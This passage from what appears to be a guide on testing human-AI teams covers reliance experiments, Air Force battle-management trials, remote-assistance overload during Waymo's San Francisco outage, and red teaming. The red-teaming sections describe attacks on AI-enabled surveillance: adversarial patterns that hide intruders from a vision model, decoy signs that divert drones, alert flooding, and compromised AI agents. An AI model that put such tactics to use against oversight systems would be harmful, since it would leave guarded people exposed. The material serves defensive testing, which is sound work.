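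An average over all ten cases would have hidden this split. The researchers conclude that anyone testing AI for safety-critical work should measure people and AI together, and include cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly. The experiment cannot predict the net effect in a hospital, because that depends on how often misleading cases occur there and because nearly all the participants were students. But it shows which cases a hospital would need to count before installing such a system.

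### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The nurse study and several other recent experiments give little reason to expect that people will catch more errors if the machine explains itself, though designers often hope they will.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. All of them saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations did not measurably change accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, and an unplanned analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Once the full explanation was on the screen, people took longer to respond if its style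 was extremely persuasive.

In the used-car experiment, explanations helped somewhat. Participants followed 74.6% of right recommendations when they had an explanation and 69.9% when they didn't. They overrode 37.7% of wrong recommendations with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Their overall accuracy rose because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. The same shift would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been wrong more than about two thirds of the time.

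Mishra and colleagues also tried showing the AI's separate results from the photographs alone and from the technical data alone. They expected people to be more cautious when the two disagreed. Disagreement made no difference to people's decisions, but agreement made them follow the overall recommendation more often, whether it was right or wrong. People overrode 35.8% of wrong recommendations, compared with 41.9% when they saw just the overall result. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. In ordinary use it often would, so the participants' reliance on it was understandable, but a designer would have to check that it does before displaying the separate results.

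Explanations can also lead people to abandon a correct answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose first and then saw the AI's suggestion. When people without AI experience had chosen correctly and then saw a wrong suggestion with a written explanation, 73.3% switched to the wrong answer. Bar charts were the most misleading format for people with AI experience, who switched in 59.0% of such cases.

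Some evidence is more positive. Marusich and colleagues cite a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations improved decisions, and their own earlier work, in which people made better decisions when they also saw how uncertain the prediction was. Raees and Papangelis found that measures meant to improve reliance, including explanations, had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. The task probably matters a good deal. Unlike a fluent paragraph about a student's chances, an explanation that points to something a person can check, such as the colour of a mushroom's gills, gives them a way to discover that the machine is wrong.

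These results come mostly from online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments, and trained operators may behave differently. Still, it seems unwise to count an explanation as a safeguard until a trial has shown that operators catch more wrong outputs with it. Another measure, requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, can reduce over-reliance, but it takes effort, as well as time that the harbour operator doesn't have.

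### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, software teams spent about two weeks building tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during combat. The experiments used military operators and simulated missions, so they were more realistic than most research on reliance. The public accounts come largely from the Air Force and focus on speed.

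The first DASH sprint took place in April. Five software teams built tools to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then similar ones with the new software. Average decision time fell to a seventh, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate as the humans. Measuring a baseline was sound, but everyone did it first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though probably not all of a sevenfold gain.

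In the second experiment, that summer, the tools matched weapons to targets. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, from the Department of War (the Department of Defense took this name in September 2025), reports that teams with and without the software competed on speed, quantity and quality. The software produced answers in under ten seconds, with accuracy similar to people's. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. Researchers also collected data on workload and teamwork, but the article gives no figures for either.

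Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the project, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said that an algorithm produced ten options in about 8 seconds, while operators took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the algorithm's options would not have worked. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He expected that people would need to check such plans for the foreseeable future.

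In the third experiment, held in September, the tools drew up whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft to another base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made, and that people took about 19 minutes.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the operators problems outside their normal training, and most of the operators knew these problems only from the air side. The operators also had to absorb about 20 pages of new documents and work with unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and data. The makers of the best tool had reformatted all of this material so that their software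 could use it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

These conditions are fair for finding out whether a tool is promising, but they are a poor basis for concluding that software plans twice as well as people, because the operators were new to the task and the 97% is the result for the best of several tools. The comparison also leaves out how well operators and software plan together. Neither account of the third experiment gives the share of plans that were viable after operators had worked on them with the software, how many bad plans the operators caught, or how many good ones they rejected. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. A tester would also need to know whether she could identify the parts that were wrong or missing.

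*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a 2026 sprint in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. The Air Force again collected workload data, and its lead researcher said the data supported the view that air and space crews face similar problems in making decisions.

If people have to check every plan, comparisons of speed should include the time they spend checking. In Claude's example, the algorithm was 120 times as fast as the operators. If an operator then spent a minute checking each of its ten options, the whole process would take just over 10 minutes and be only about 1.6 times as fast as the operators alone. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, one person would need nearly 17 hours to check one tool's solutions.

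## Testing overload, lost links and fallback procedures

Someone who can check one machine's work in time may fall behind when many machines need help at once. A team can therefore pass every trial with one machine, or with several that need attention at different times, and fail the first time something disturbs all of them together. Testers have to create this kind of disturbance themselves, and a few calculations help them decide how severe to make it.

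### How many machines one person can look after

Robotics researchers call this number the *fan-out*. Suppose a machine can run without help for a time N, and each intervention takes a time I. While the first machine runs by itself, the person can attend to N / I others, so the fan-out is

N / I + 1

Suppose a robotaxi needs a 30-second answer from a remote employee once every two hours (7,200 seconds). The car runs alone for the other 7,170 seconds, so one person can look after 7,170 / 30 + 1 = 240 cars.

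The formula assumes that no two machines need help at once. It assumes that every intervention takes the same time, even when the person must first work out what is going on around a machine they haven't looked at for hours. It also assumes that one machine's trouble doesn't spread to others, and that the person can work every second of the shift.

The fan-out formula overestimated how many harbour patrol boats one operator could handle. In the busy port, each boat raises an alert every 180 seconds on average and a check takes 20 seconds, so the formula allows 160 / 20 + 1 = 9 boats per operator. The operator there had only six and still missed the time limit on more than half of the alerts. Fan-out is best used as an upper limit for ruling out staffing plans, since a plan within the limit may still fail.

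### When requests arrive together

In *remote assistance*, a person at another location answers a vehicle's requests or gives it advice, but does not drive it. Suppose ten people do this for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, and each vehicle normally sends one request every two hours. Then an event such as a power cut raises the rate to six requests per vehicle per hour.

| | Ordinary day | During the event |
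|---|---|---|
| Requests from the fleet per hour | 500 | 6,000 |
| Staff needed to keep up, at 30 seconds a request | 4.2 | 50 |
| Requests that ten staff can answer per hour | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Growth of the queue per hour | None | 4,800 |

On the ordinary day, about four of the ten people are busy at any moment, and only about 1% of requests have to wait if they arrive at random, so a manager could reasonably think the centre is overstaffed. During the event, the queue grows by 80 requests a minute for as long as requests keep arriving at that rate. Even 50 people would not quite be enough, because random arrivals bunch together. With 60, roughly one request in ten would still wait.

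A vehicle waiting for an answer usually stops sending new requests, so the queue levels off once most of the fleet is standing still. Ten people answer 1,200 requests an hour, as many as 200 moving vehicles send at six each. The other 800 vehicles are stationary, and each waits about 40 minutes. After the event ends, the staff need almost another hour to clear the queue.

Hiring 40 more people for a rare event is expensive. The alternative is to cut requests by at least 80%, to 1.2 or fewer per vehicle per hour, or to let one answer serve many vehicles. Accidents and bad weather can cause such a surge, which is enough to justify the test, and an adversary could also cause one deliberately.

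### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages.

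The timeline below combines two filings to California's utilities regulator. One is from Waymo (2026), and the other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | First signals go dark. By Waymo's account, its cars cross them without notable trouble for the first few hours |
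| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation and have to spend time moving a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power. Around this time, dispatchers begin calling its emergency hotline |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
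| 5:43 PM | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 PM | The city receives the most reports of stuck cars |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Waymo objects that not all of the stops happened at dark signals and that ordinary congestion caused some. It also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

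The city's records probably miss many incidents, because staff put their emergency work first. Even so, they include 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Six months earlier, on 8 June, dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response. Though small, that incident was evidence that emergency crews could not count on reaching Waymo quickly.

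The pattern at the dark signals resembles the queue above. Staff kept up for hours, and the service collapsed quickly once requests exceeded what they could answer. The numbers are harder to check. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or about ten from each of the 829 cars. A backlog formed anyway, so requests must have come faster than that, answers must have taken longer, or fewer people must have been available. Waymo has not published which. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

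According to Waymo's letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, remote staff normally answer requests from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars, and they usually reply within seconds. Most of the time the software resolves the issue before anyone replies. At dark signals, however, the cars that had asked for confirmation waited until they got it. An average over all requests would hide this difference, so testers should separately count the requests during which a vehicle stands still.

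The letter also states that Waymo plans its staffing from trip forecasts and request rates by city and time of day. Such a plan covers rush hour, but it would not account for a power cut unless the planners had included one.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He seems largely right, although the rule that made cars wait was part of the software, and Waymo changed the software in response. A code reviewer would have seen the rule and could have found it sensible, because it is sensible for one car at one dark signal.

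The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each vehicle as independent.

### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo now has an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context to send fewer requests. Marking a region is the more promising change because one human decision applies to many cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars in operation, or to say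 when capacity would grow.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. Waymo told the utilities regulator that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's rulemaking. California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules in April 2026, 20 months after its first draft. From July, someone who knows the vehicle's situation must answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Local emergency officials may also order companies to clear an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,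 Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

A test should time both how long it takes to answer a car's call and how long it takes for the car to move, because answering in 30 seconds doesn't move the car. The new reporting rule requires companies to report "immobilisations", including whether several vehicles were stuck at once, but the term covers only vehicles that a person has to retrieve or drive away. A car that blocks a street for half an hour while it waits for an answer, and then drives on, does not count. Over 96% of the long stops in San Francisco ended with the car driving on.

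### School buses and a wrong answer

In San Francisco the answers came too late. In Austin, Texas, at least one answer was wrong.

US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car passed such a bus. NHTSA judged it very likely that this had happened before, based on the number of miles Waymo's cars were driving. Austin's school district later documented 19 such cases and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times.

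Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the autumn cases to a software fault. A release that Waymo deployed widely in September changed how the software predicted other vehicles' intentions. The cars are supposed to avoid obstructing buses, and some that had stopped for a school bus moved off because the software calculated that they were blocking the bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The report does not mention remote staff.

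According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus on the morning of 12 January and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

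The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not determined a probable cause. They establish that a remote employee gave a wrong answer and that the car then moved off, but not why the employee was wrong or whether remote staff played any part in the other cases. The employee was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, which the Senate report criticises, cannot explain this case.

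The Senate report also cites the incident as a reason to doubt companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's letter describes cars refusing a suggested path when conditions make it unsafe. But a false statement about a bus's lights may not trigger this refusal if the road ahead looks clear. Testers should therefore send each kind of wrong answer, including false facts and unsafe routes, and record which ones the vehicle acts on.

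They should also mix questions with known answers into the staff's ordinary work, on quiet shifts and during a surge. They should count wrong "no" answers about a school bus separately, because a wrong "no" can endanger a child, while a wrong "yes" only causes a delay. Requiring a second person to confirm every "no" would help, but less than one might hope, because both people would be looking at the same picture and one cause could mislead both, as with the two Patriot batteries.

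Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally after the recall. The NTSB looked into another incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the software fix. It adds that the agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

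Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but it does not mean there were no incidents. Waymo's recall report describes a school bus passing in September 2025 that led to no citation, and schools are closed for part of the period since March.

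### Injecting failures

*Failure injection* means deliberately causing a fault in a working system and watching how people and machines respond. To test a remote-assistance centre, testers could raise the request rate in steps from an ordinary load, without telling the staff when. At each step they record how many requests staff answer in time, how many answers are right, and how many vehicles are standing still. The team's real capacity is the rate at which waits begin to climb, and the fallback procedure should be triggered well below it. In the example of ten staff and 1,000 vehicles, capacity is at most 1.2 requests per vehicle per hour, so an alarm might sound at 0.9.

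The table lists further suggested tests for this kind of fleet. The limits are invented, and a real team would take them from its concept of operations.

| Failure | How to inject it | The design fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Cut it for one vehicle, then for every vehicle in a district | Any vehicle stops on tram tracks or across a fire station's exit |
| Link returns | Restore all the connections at once | Any vehicle carries out a command from before the cut |
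| Shift change | Start a surge five minutes before it | The new staff cannot list the vehicles that are waiting |
| Untrained bystander | Ask a bus driver with no briefing to get a stopped vehicle out of the way | It has not moved after five minutes |
| Emergency crew | Have real dispatchers call the hotline during a surge | A call waits more than 30 seconds, or the vehicle more than five minutes |
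| Power cut at the centre | Switch off one site | The other sites do not take over its requests within a minute |

Testers should also combine failures, because failures occur together in real events, and a centre that could cope with one might not cope with several at once. The San Francisco outage increased the cars' requests, worsened traffic, raised emergency calls by about 40% and cut power at Waymo's own facilities.

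The fallback procedure needs its own test, which should run until the last vehicle is off the road. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began, but the most reports of stuck cars came in the next two hours. Vehicles returning to a depot still encounter dark traffic signals and may need help.

#### Lost and slow links

Two other companies, Motional and Nuro, told the Senate office that their cars bring themselves to a safe stop if the connection fails. The Senate report notes that this assumes a car can get off the road without help. Stopping also works less well when many cars lose their connection at once. If 300 cars stop during a network failure and all send a request when it ends, ten people need 15 minutes to answer them.

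Slow links matter too. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Both are short compared with the seconds a person takes to answer a question, though they would matter more for remote steering. A median also doesn't show the worst delays. May Mobility, another robotaxi company, reported delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds that could reach 500, and a failing network may be far slower. Testers should use the worst delays they can find in the logs, especially from days when the mobile network was overloaded.

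#### Shift changes, bystanders and emergency crews

At a shift change, the employees who know which vehicles are in trouble go home. Sharing requests among a pool of employees creates a smaller version of this problem all day, because a car's second request may reach someone who never saw the first. Testers can check for this by having one vehicle send two related requests and asking the employee who receives the second what happened earlier.

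Firefighters in San Francisco may first try to direct a stopped car with hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker, and finally move the car themselves if the company releases it. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers, but the nearest person may be a tram driver or a passer-by. A trial that uses only trained firefighters will make the procedure look faster than it is.

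San Francisco wants regulators to require exercises with city agencies, on a scale that grows with the fleet. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an emergency. These exercises are cheap and good at exposing a missing telephone number or an unclear line of authority, but they can't show how long people would stay on hold. Measuring that requires real callers and a real queue.

### Mixing live and simulated machines

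Few testers can block a city's streets with 1,000 cars. Military trainers have long dealt with this kind of limit by mixing three kinds of simulation. In *live* simulation, real people operate real equipment. In *virtual* simulation, they operate simulated equipment, as in a flight simulator. In *constructive* simulation, a computer generates both the people and the equipment.

A remote-assistance centre could run 20 real cars on closed roads and 980 simulated ones, all sending requests to the same ten employees. The staff should not be able to tell which requests are real. The simulated cars create most of the workload, and testers can watch the real ones to see whether an answer gets a vehicle moving and what an emergency crew does when it doesn't.

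The simulated requests have to arrive as they would in an emergency. If the simulator draws them independently from the logs of ordinary days, it repeats the assumption that the exercise is supposed to test, and the team will probably pass. Testers can instead use the logs of a past outage or make many cars fail for the same reason. They also need to let stopped cars block others, because the queue calculation leaves this out.

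Simulators cannot reproduce some conditions. Staff in an exercise know that no child is in danger, and they expect something to happen, as they would not after six quiet months. Simulated drivers do not improvise like real drivers stuck behind a robot, and a simulated radio network fails only in the ways its programmers thought of. Interactions between products from different companies are particularly easy to miss.

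Two US Navy tests off California in the summer of 2025 show that live trials can reveal weaknesses but also endanger people and boats. Reuters reported that August that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a test and that a second, made by another company, ran into it while officials were trying to fix the fault. Weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A source told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The source was anonymous, so this explanation carries less weight than an investigators' report would. Even so, a concept of operations for such boats should at least cover towing, including how the towing crew can be sure that the other boat's engine will stay off.

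## Testing whether an adversary can exploit the way the team works

An adversary can choose when and where to strike, whereas power cuts and network failures happen by chance. Good procedures help the adversary because people and machines follow them reliably, so someone who has watched a team for a few weeks may know what it will do next without touching its software. A *red team* is a group that plays the adversary to find weaknesses before a real one does, and it can attack a team's procedures as well as its computers.

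### How a sound procedure becomes a weakness

An opponent can exploit a procedure if they can trigger it, predict the response, and benefit from it. Defenders need to prevent only one of these. The table applies these three conditions to three general kinds of weakness, using invented rules for the harbour patrol boats.

| Kind | Sound rule | What an opponent gains | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
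| Diverting attention | The nearest boat investigates any unexplained radar contact | Nobody watches the stretch that the boat has left | A boat may leave only if another can cover its stretch |
| Flooding people with alerts | Every vessel that comes near raises an alert | The operator is late for the alert that matters, or no longer believes it | The software groups related alerts, and a sudden rush counts as a warning in itself |
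| Imitating what the rules treat as friendly | A vessel in distress may pass | An intruder gets in unchecked | The vessel may pass, but a boat escorts it |

Flooding can work even when it stays within the operators' capacity, unlike in the earlier overload calculations. Suppose the operators get 100 alerts a week, five of them for real intruders. An adversary who adds 400 harmless alerts raises the load to only three an hour, but cuts the share of real intruders from 5% to 1%. The operators still have time to check every picture, but they have learned from experience to expect nothing in it.

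The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired after getting no reply to its identification signal. A more lenient rule would protect friendly aircraft with broken equipment, but it would also help an enemy who imitates them. Whenever a rule for identifying friendly aircraft changes, testers therefore need to count both the friendly aircraft fired on and the enemy aircraft let through.

Keeping the rules secret is a weak defence, since anyone on the quay can see what the boats do. Varying the response at random works better against an observer, but also makes the boats harder for their operator to predict. It seems best to begin with the third condition and design responses that give an opponent little advantage even when the opponent can predict them.

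### STPA for security

In STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, analysts also ask how an adversary could cause each unsafe control action. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) argue in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent. One fix may therefore prevent both. For example, if the patrol boat stops automatically whenever nobody is steering, it will stop whether the alert that distracted the operator was genuine or planted.

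Analysts who consider only accidents can reasonably put a rare coincidence at the bottom of their list of scenarios, but they should rank it higher if an adversary could arrange it.

The method also changes what each side tries to do. Traditionally, defenders install a prescribed set of security controls and attackers look for ways around them. In the approach Walsh and colleagues describe, defenders design the whole system to stay within its safety and security constraints, while attackers work backwards from the harm they want to cause.

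### The drone-swarm wargame

In March 2026, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute presented a wargame about a drone swarm that guards the perimeter of a military base under a single operator. The operator tells an AI agent what the swarm should achieve, and the agent turns this into commands for the drones. A computer-vision model analyses the sensor data, and the operator receives alerts.

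The defenders, called Blue, analysed this design with STPA-Sec. The attackers, called Red, had incomplete knowledge of it and used a modified form of the method:

1. Choose which of the possible losses to cause.
2. Work out what any system of this type must be able to do, whatever its design.
3. Identify commands that would be unsafe in such a system.
4. Look for attacks that would lead to those commands, preferring attacks that would work against many designs, and list what the attackers would need to find out first.

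In the second step, Red listed five responsibilities: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles, turning the plan into actions, keeping the drone stable and on course, and recognising what to report. All five existed in Blue's design. Both teams also named the same four losses, but Blue listed death and injury first, while Red started with the loss of sensitive information. Their hazards mostly matched too, but Blue had missed one, that a drone might become uncontrollable.

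Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks in detail. All three are meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone raises no alert even though an unidentified person is present.

| Attack | Blue's defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders disguise themselves as friendly forces | Visual tags that identify friendly forces to the system | Fails |
| Intruders carry patterns designed to make the vision model overlook them | Blue had considered special training for the model and processing of the images | Undecided without a practical test |
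| Intruders create ambiguous signs that draw a drone away from its route | None | Succeeds |

Red identified 21 attacks, and 20 (95%) were relevant to the system. Of the 21, Blue had not anticipated 11 (52%), and 10 (48%) succeeded at least in part. Several targeted the operator or the rules, for example by overwhelming the operator with alerts from the whole swarm or making two drones investigate something at the same time.

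#### Why the investigation rule was a flaw in the concept

The third attack worked because the drones automatically investigate anything ambiguous. The rule is sensible, and a drone that leaves its route to investigate is doing what its designers intended, so a reviewer who compared the code with the requirement would find no mistake. The weakness is an unwritten assumption that ambiguous signs occur independently of where and when an intruder arrives.

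A hypothetical example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose ambiguous signs appear by chance twice an hour on each drone's stretch of the perimeter, and each takes three minutes to investigate. The drone is then away for six minutes an hour, so an intruder who comes at a random moment has a 10% chance of finding it gone. An intruder who can produce the sign will find it gone nearly every time. A test with randomly timed signs would correctly show the drone on its route 90% of the time, but that figure would not predict how often the drone would be there when an opponent came.

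Repairing the rule means deciding how many drones may be away at once, who covers for them, and what happens to signs that no drone is free to check. These decisions belong in the concept of operations. They also interact. If those signs go to the operator, an adversary who can no longer divert more drones can flood the operator with signs instead.

#### How far the results go

This was one exercise with one scenario, and the teams decided the outcomes largely on paper. For instance, the disguise fails only if intruders cannot obtain or copy a tag, and the diversion works only if the operator doesn't notice an empty stretch and call the drone back. Either result might change in the field.

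The percentages describe the attacks on Red's list, not the odds that a real attack would succeed. A real opponent would concentrate on the easiest of the ten successful attacks rather than pick from all 21 at random, so the 11 failures offer limited reassurance.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec lets defenders anticipate attacks. Blue anticipated ten of the 21 attacks, which is useful but less than half. Both teams also used versions of the same method, so a Red team that thought differently might have surprised Blue more often. Because no team worked without STPA-Sec, the exercise cannot show that the method beats ordinary red teaming. Its more modest but most convincing result is that it separated defences people could judge by discussion from those that need a practical test, such as the defence against the patterns.

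### Attacking the model or the whole system

Many red teams that specialise in AI would have spent their time on the vision model and might never have read the investigation rule. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) criticise this habit in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They argue that attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness lies in the AI or in the software around it. A red team that attacks only the model therefore fails to imitate a real adversary.

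Their evidence comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, the older practice of attacking an organisation's computer systems. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. No AI paper reported scanning the wider system or analysing its vulnerabilities. Published papers may not reflect what companies and armed forces do in private.

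Sinha and colleagues also complain that AI red teams often don't say which adversary they are imitating. Critics say, for example, that research on getting language models to produce forbidden content doesn't consider whether an adversary could find the same content with a web search. Cyber red teams usually begin by describing an opponent's goals, resources and methods, which helps them focus on the weaknesses that opponent would probably exploit.

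Other specialists hold that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software and needs its own red teams, with their own rules for reporting what they find. They fear that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reject this separation because components that are safe individually can form an unsafe system when combined.

Sinha and colleagues accept much of the case for expertise on models. AI models fail in ways that are hard to foresee and explain, and some of their weaknesses have no known repair. For more than a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool classifiers, but they have made little progress in making classifiers robust. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend layers of defence that don't depend on a perfectly secure model.

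The wargame supports both sides of this argument. Participants found the diversion just by discussing the rules, but discussion could not show whether a pattern would hide a person from the vision model. Only people who know how to attack such models can test that, and the designers need the result to decide whether a second sensor is worth its cost.

The criticism could go further. Sinha and colleagues call for thinking about the whole system, but they mean only software, AI and the interaction between the two. A red team could follow their advice and still overlook the operator, the shift pattern and the rule about vessels in distress.

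### Operators who are deceived or too suspicious

A deceived operator may be hard to tell from one who has made an honest mistake, or from one who is working for the other side. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the Air Force's DASH experiments, proposes finding compromised team members with *bait tasks*, which look like normal work but have answers that only the command centre knows. Ground vehicles photograph objects that the centre has placed, the AI agent receives inputs with known answers, and human analysts classify previously verified pictures. When a team member fails, the centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI agent, or replaces the analyst.

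The researchers tested this in a simulated surveillance mission, running each of four versions of the team 100 times. In one comparison, they made every member highly vulnerable and set a moderate rate of attacks. The team with bait tasks succeeded in over 80% of missions, compared with about 60% for a team with the same defences but no bait, and about 10% for a team with no defences. The figures for the heaviest attacks are less certain, because the paper gives success rates of about 80%, 70% and 60% in different places.

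The analyst in this study was simulated too. Wan and colleagues assumed that 5% of attempts to manipulate an analyst would succeed, compared with 10% for the AI agent and 30% for a vehicle. The results follow from those assumptions, so they cannot show whether a real analyst would become suspicious.

Bait tasks could also remove good people. An honest analyst who classifies 95% of pictures correctly has a 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, chance of getting at least one of 20 bait pictures wrong. If one error is enough for replacement, the team will soon lose most of its honest analysts. A disloyal analyst could answer nearly everything correctly and lie only when it matters. The scheme is also predictable. When the AI and the analyst disagree, the centre lowers its trust in everyone involved, so an opponent who can provoke disagreements could keep the centre busy testing loyal members.

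Training operators to be more suspicious has a similar drawback. If deceptions are rare, false reports can far outnumber true ones, as with the baggage scanner's false alarms. A trial of operators' suspicion should therefore include ordinary faults and uneventful shifts, and count false reports as well as missed deceptions.

Agreement between sources needs its own test because it can make people more willing to follow advice, as in the used-car experiment. An adversary who can influence two sources at once could exploit this. Testers can give operators two false reports that agree and have a common cause, then record whether anyone asks where the reports came from.

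### Testing the rules with real operators

A paper exercise like the wargame can identify, with few resources, possible weaknesses to test in a live or simulated trial. To test the investigation rule, operators could supervise a simulated swarm over several ordinary shifts. Ambiguous signs would appear at random in half of the shifts, while a red team would choose when and where the same number of signs appear in the other half. The testers would compare the share of intruders that the team detects and the longest time that any stretch goes unwatched. Because the number of signs is the same, the difference between the two halves measures how much the opponent gains from planning.

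The red team should have the written concept of operations, even if a real opponent would not. It can then spend its limited time trying to exploit the rules instead of discovering them, and the defenders learn how well the concept would work against an opponent who had figured it out. A second red team that knows only what an outsider could observe would show how long an opponent would need to do that.

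Sinha and colleagues recommend that the red team and its host agree on rules of engagement before such a trial, including the scope, the adversary to imitate, and what the red team may not do. If the trial uses real boats or drones, the rules should also include a signal that stops the exercise at once and a way for operators to tell a real emergency, such as a yacht fire, from a staged one.

### What US test rules require

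A 2020 US Department of Defense instruction calls for representative users in operational cyber testing. It lets testers include operators, help desks, training and procedures "as applicable", which leaves much to their judgement.

The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) requires operational testers to look for vulnerabilities in a system's design and in its tactics, techniques and procedures, the military term for how a unit does its work. Testers must try to degrade critical functions while trained users carry out missions, and must represent both the most likely and the most dangerous adversary actions. They also evaluate whether users can detect an attack, respond and recover. How the Department buys a system affects whether testers repeat the adversarial tests for later decisions.

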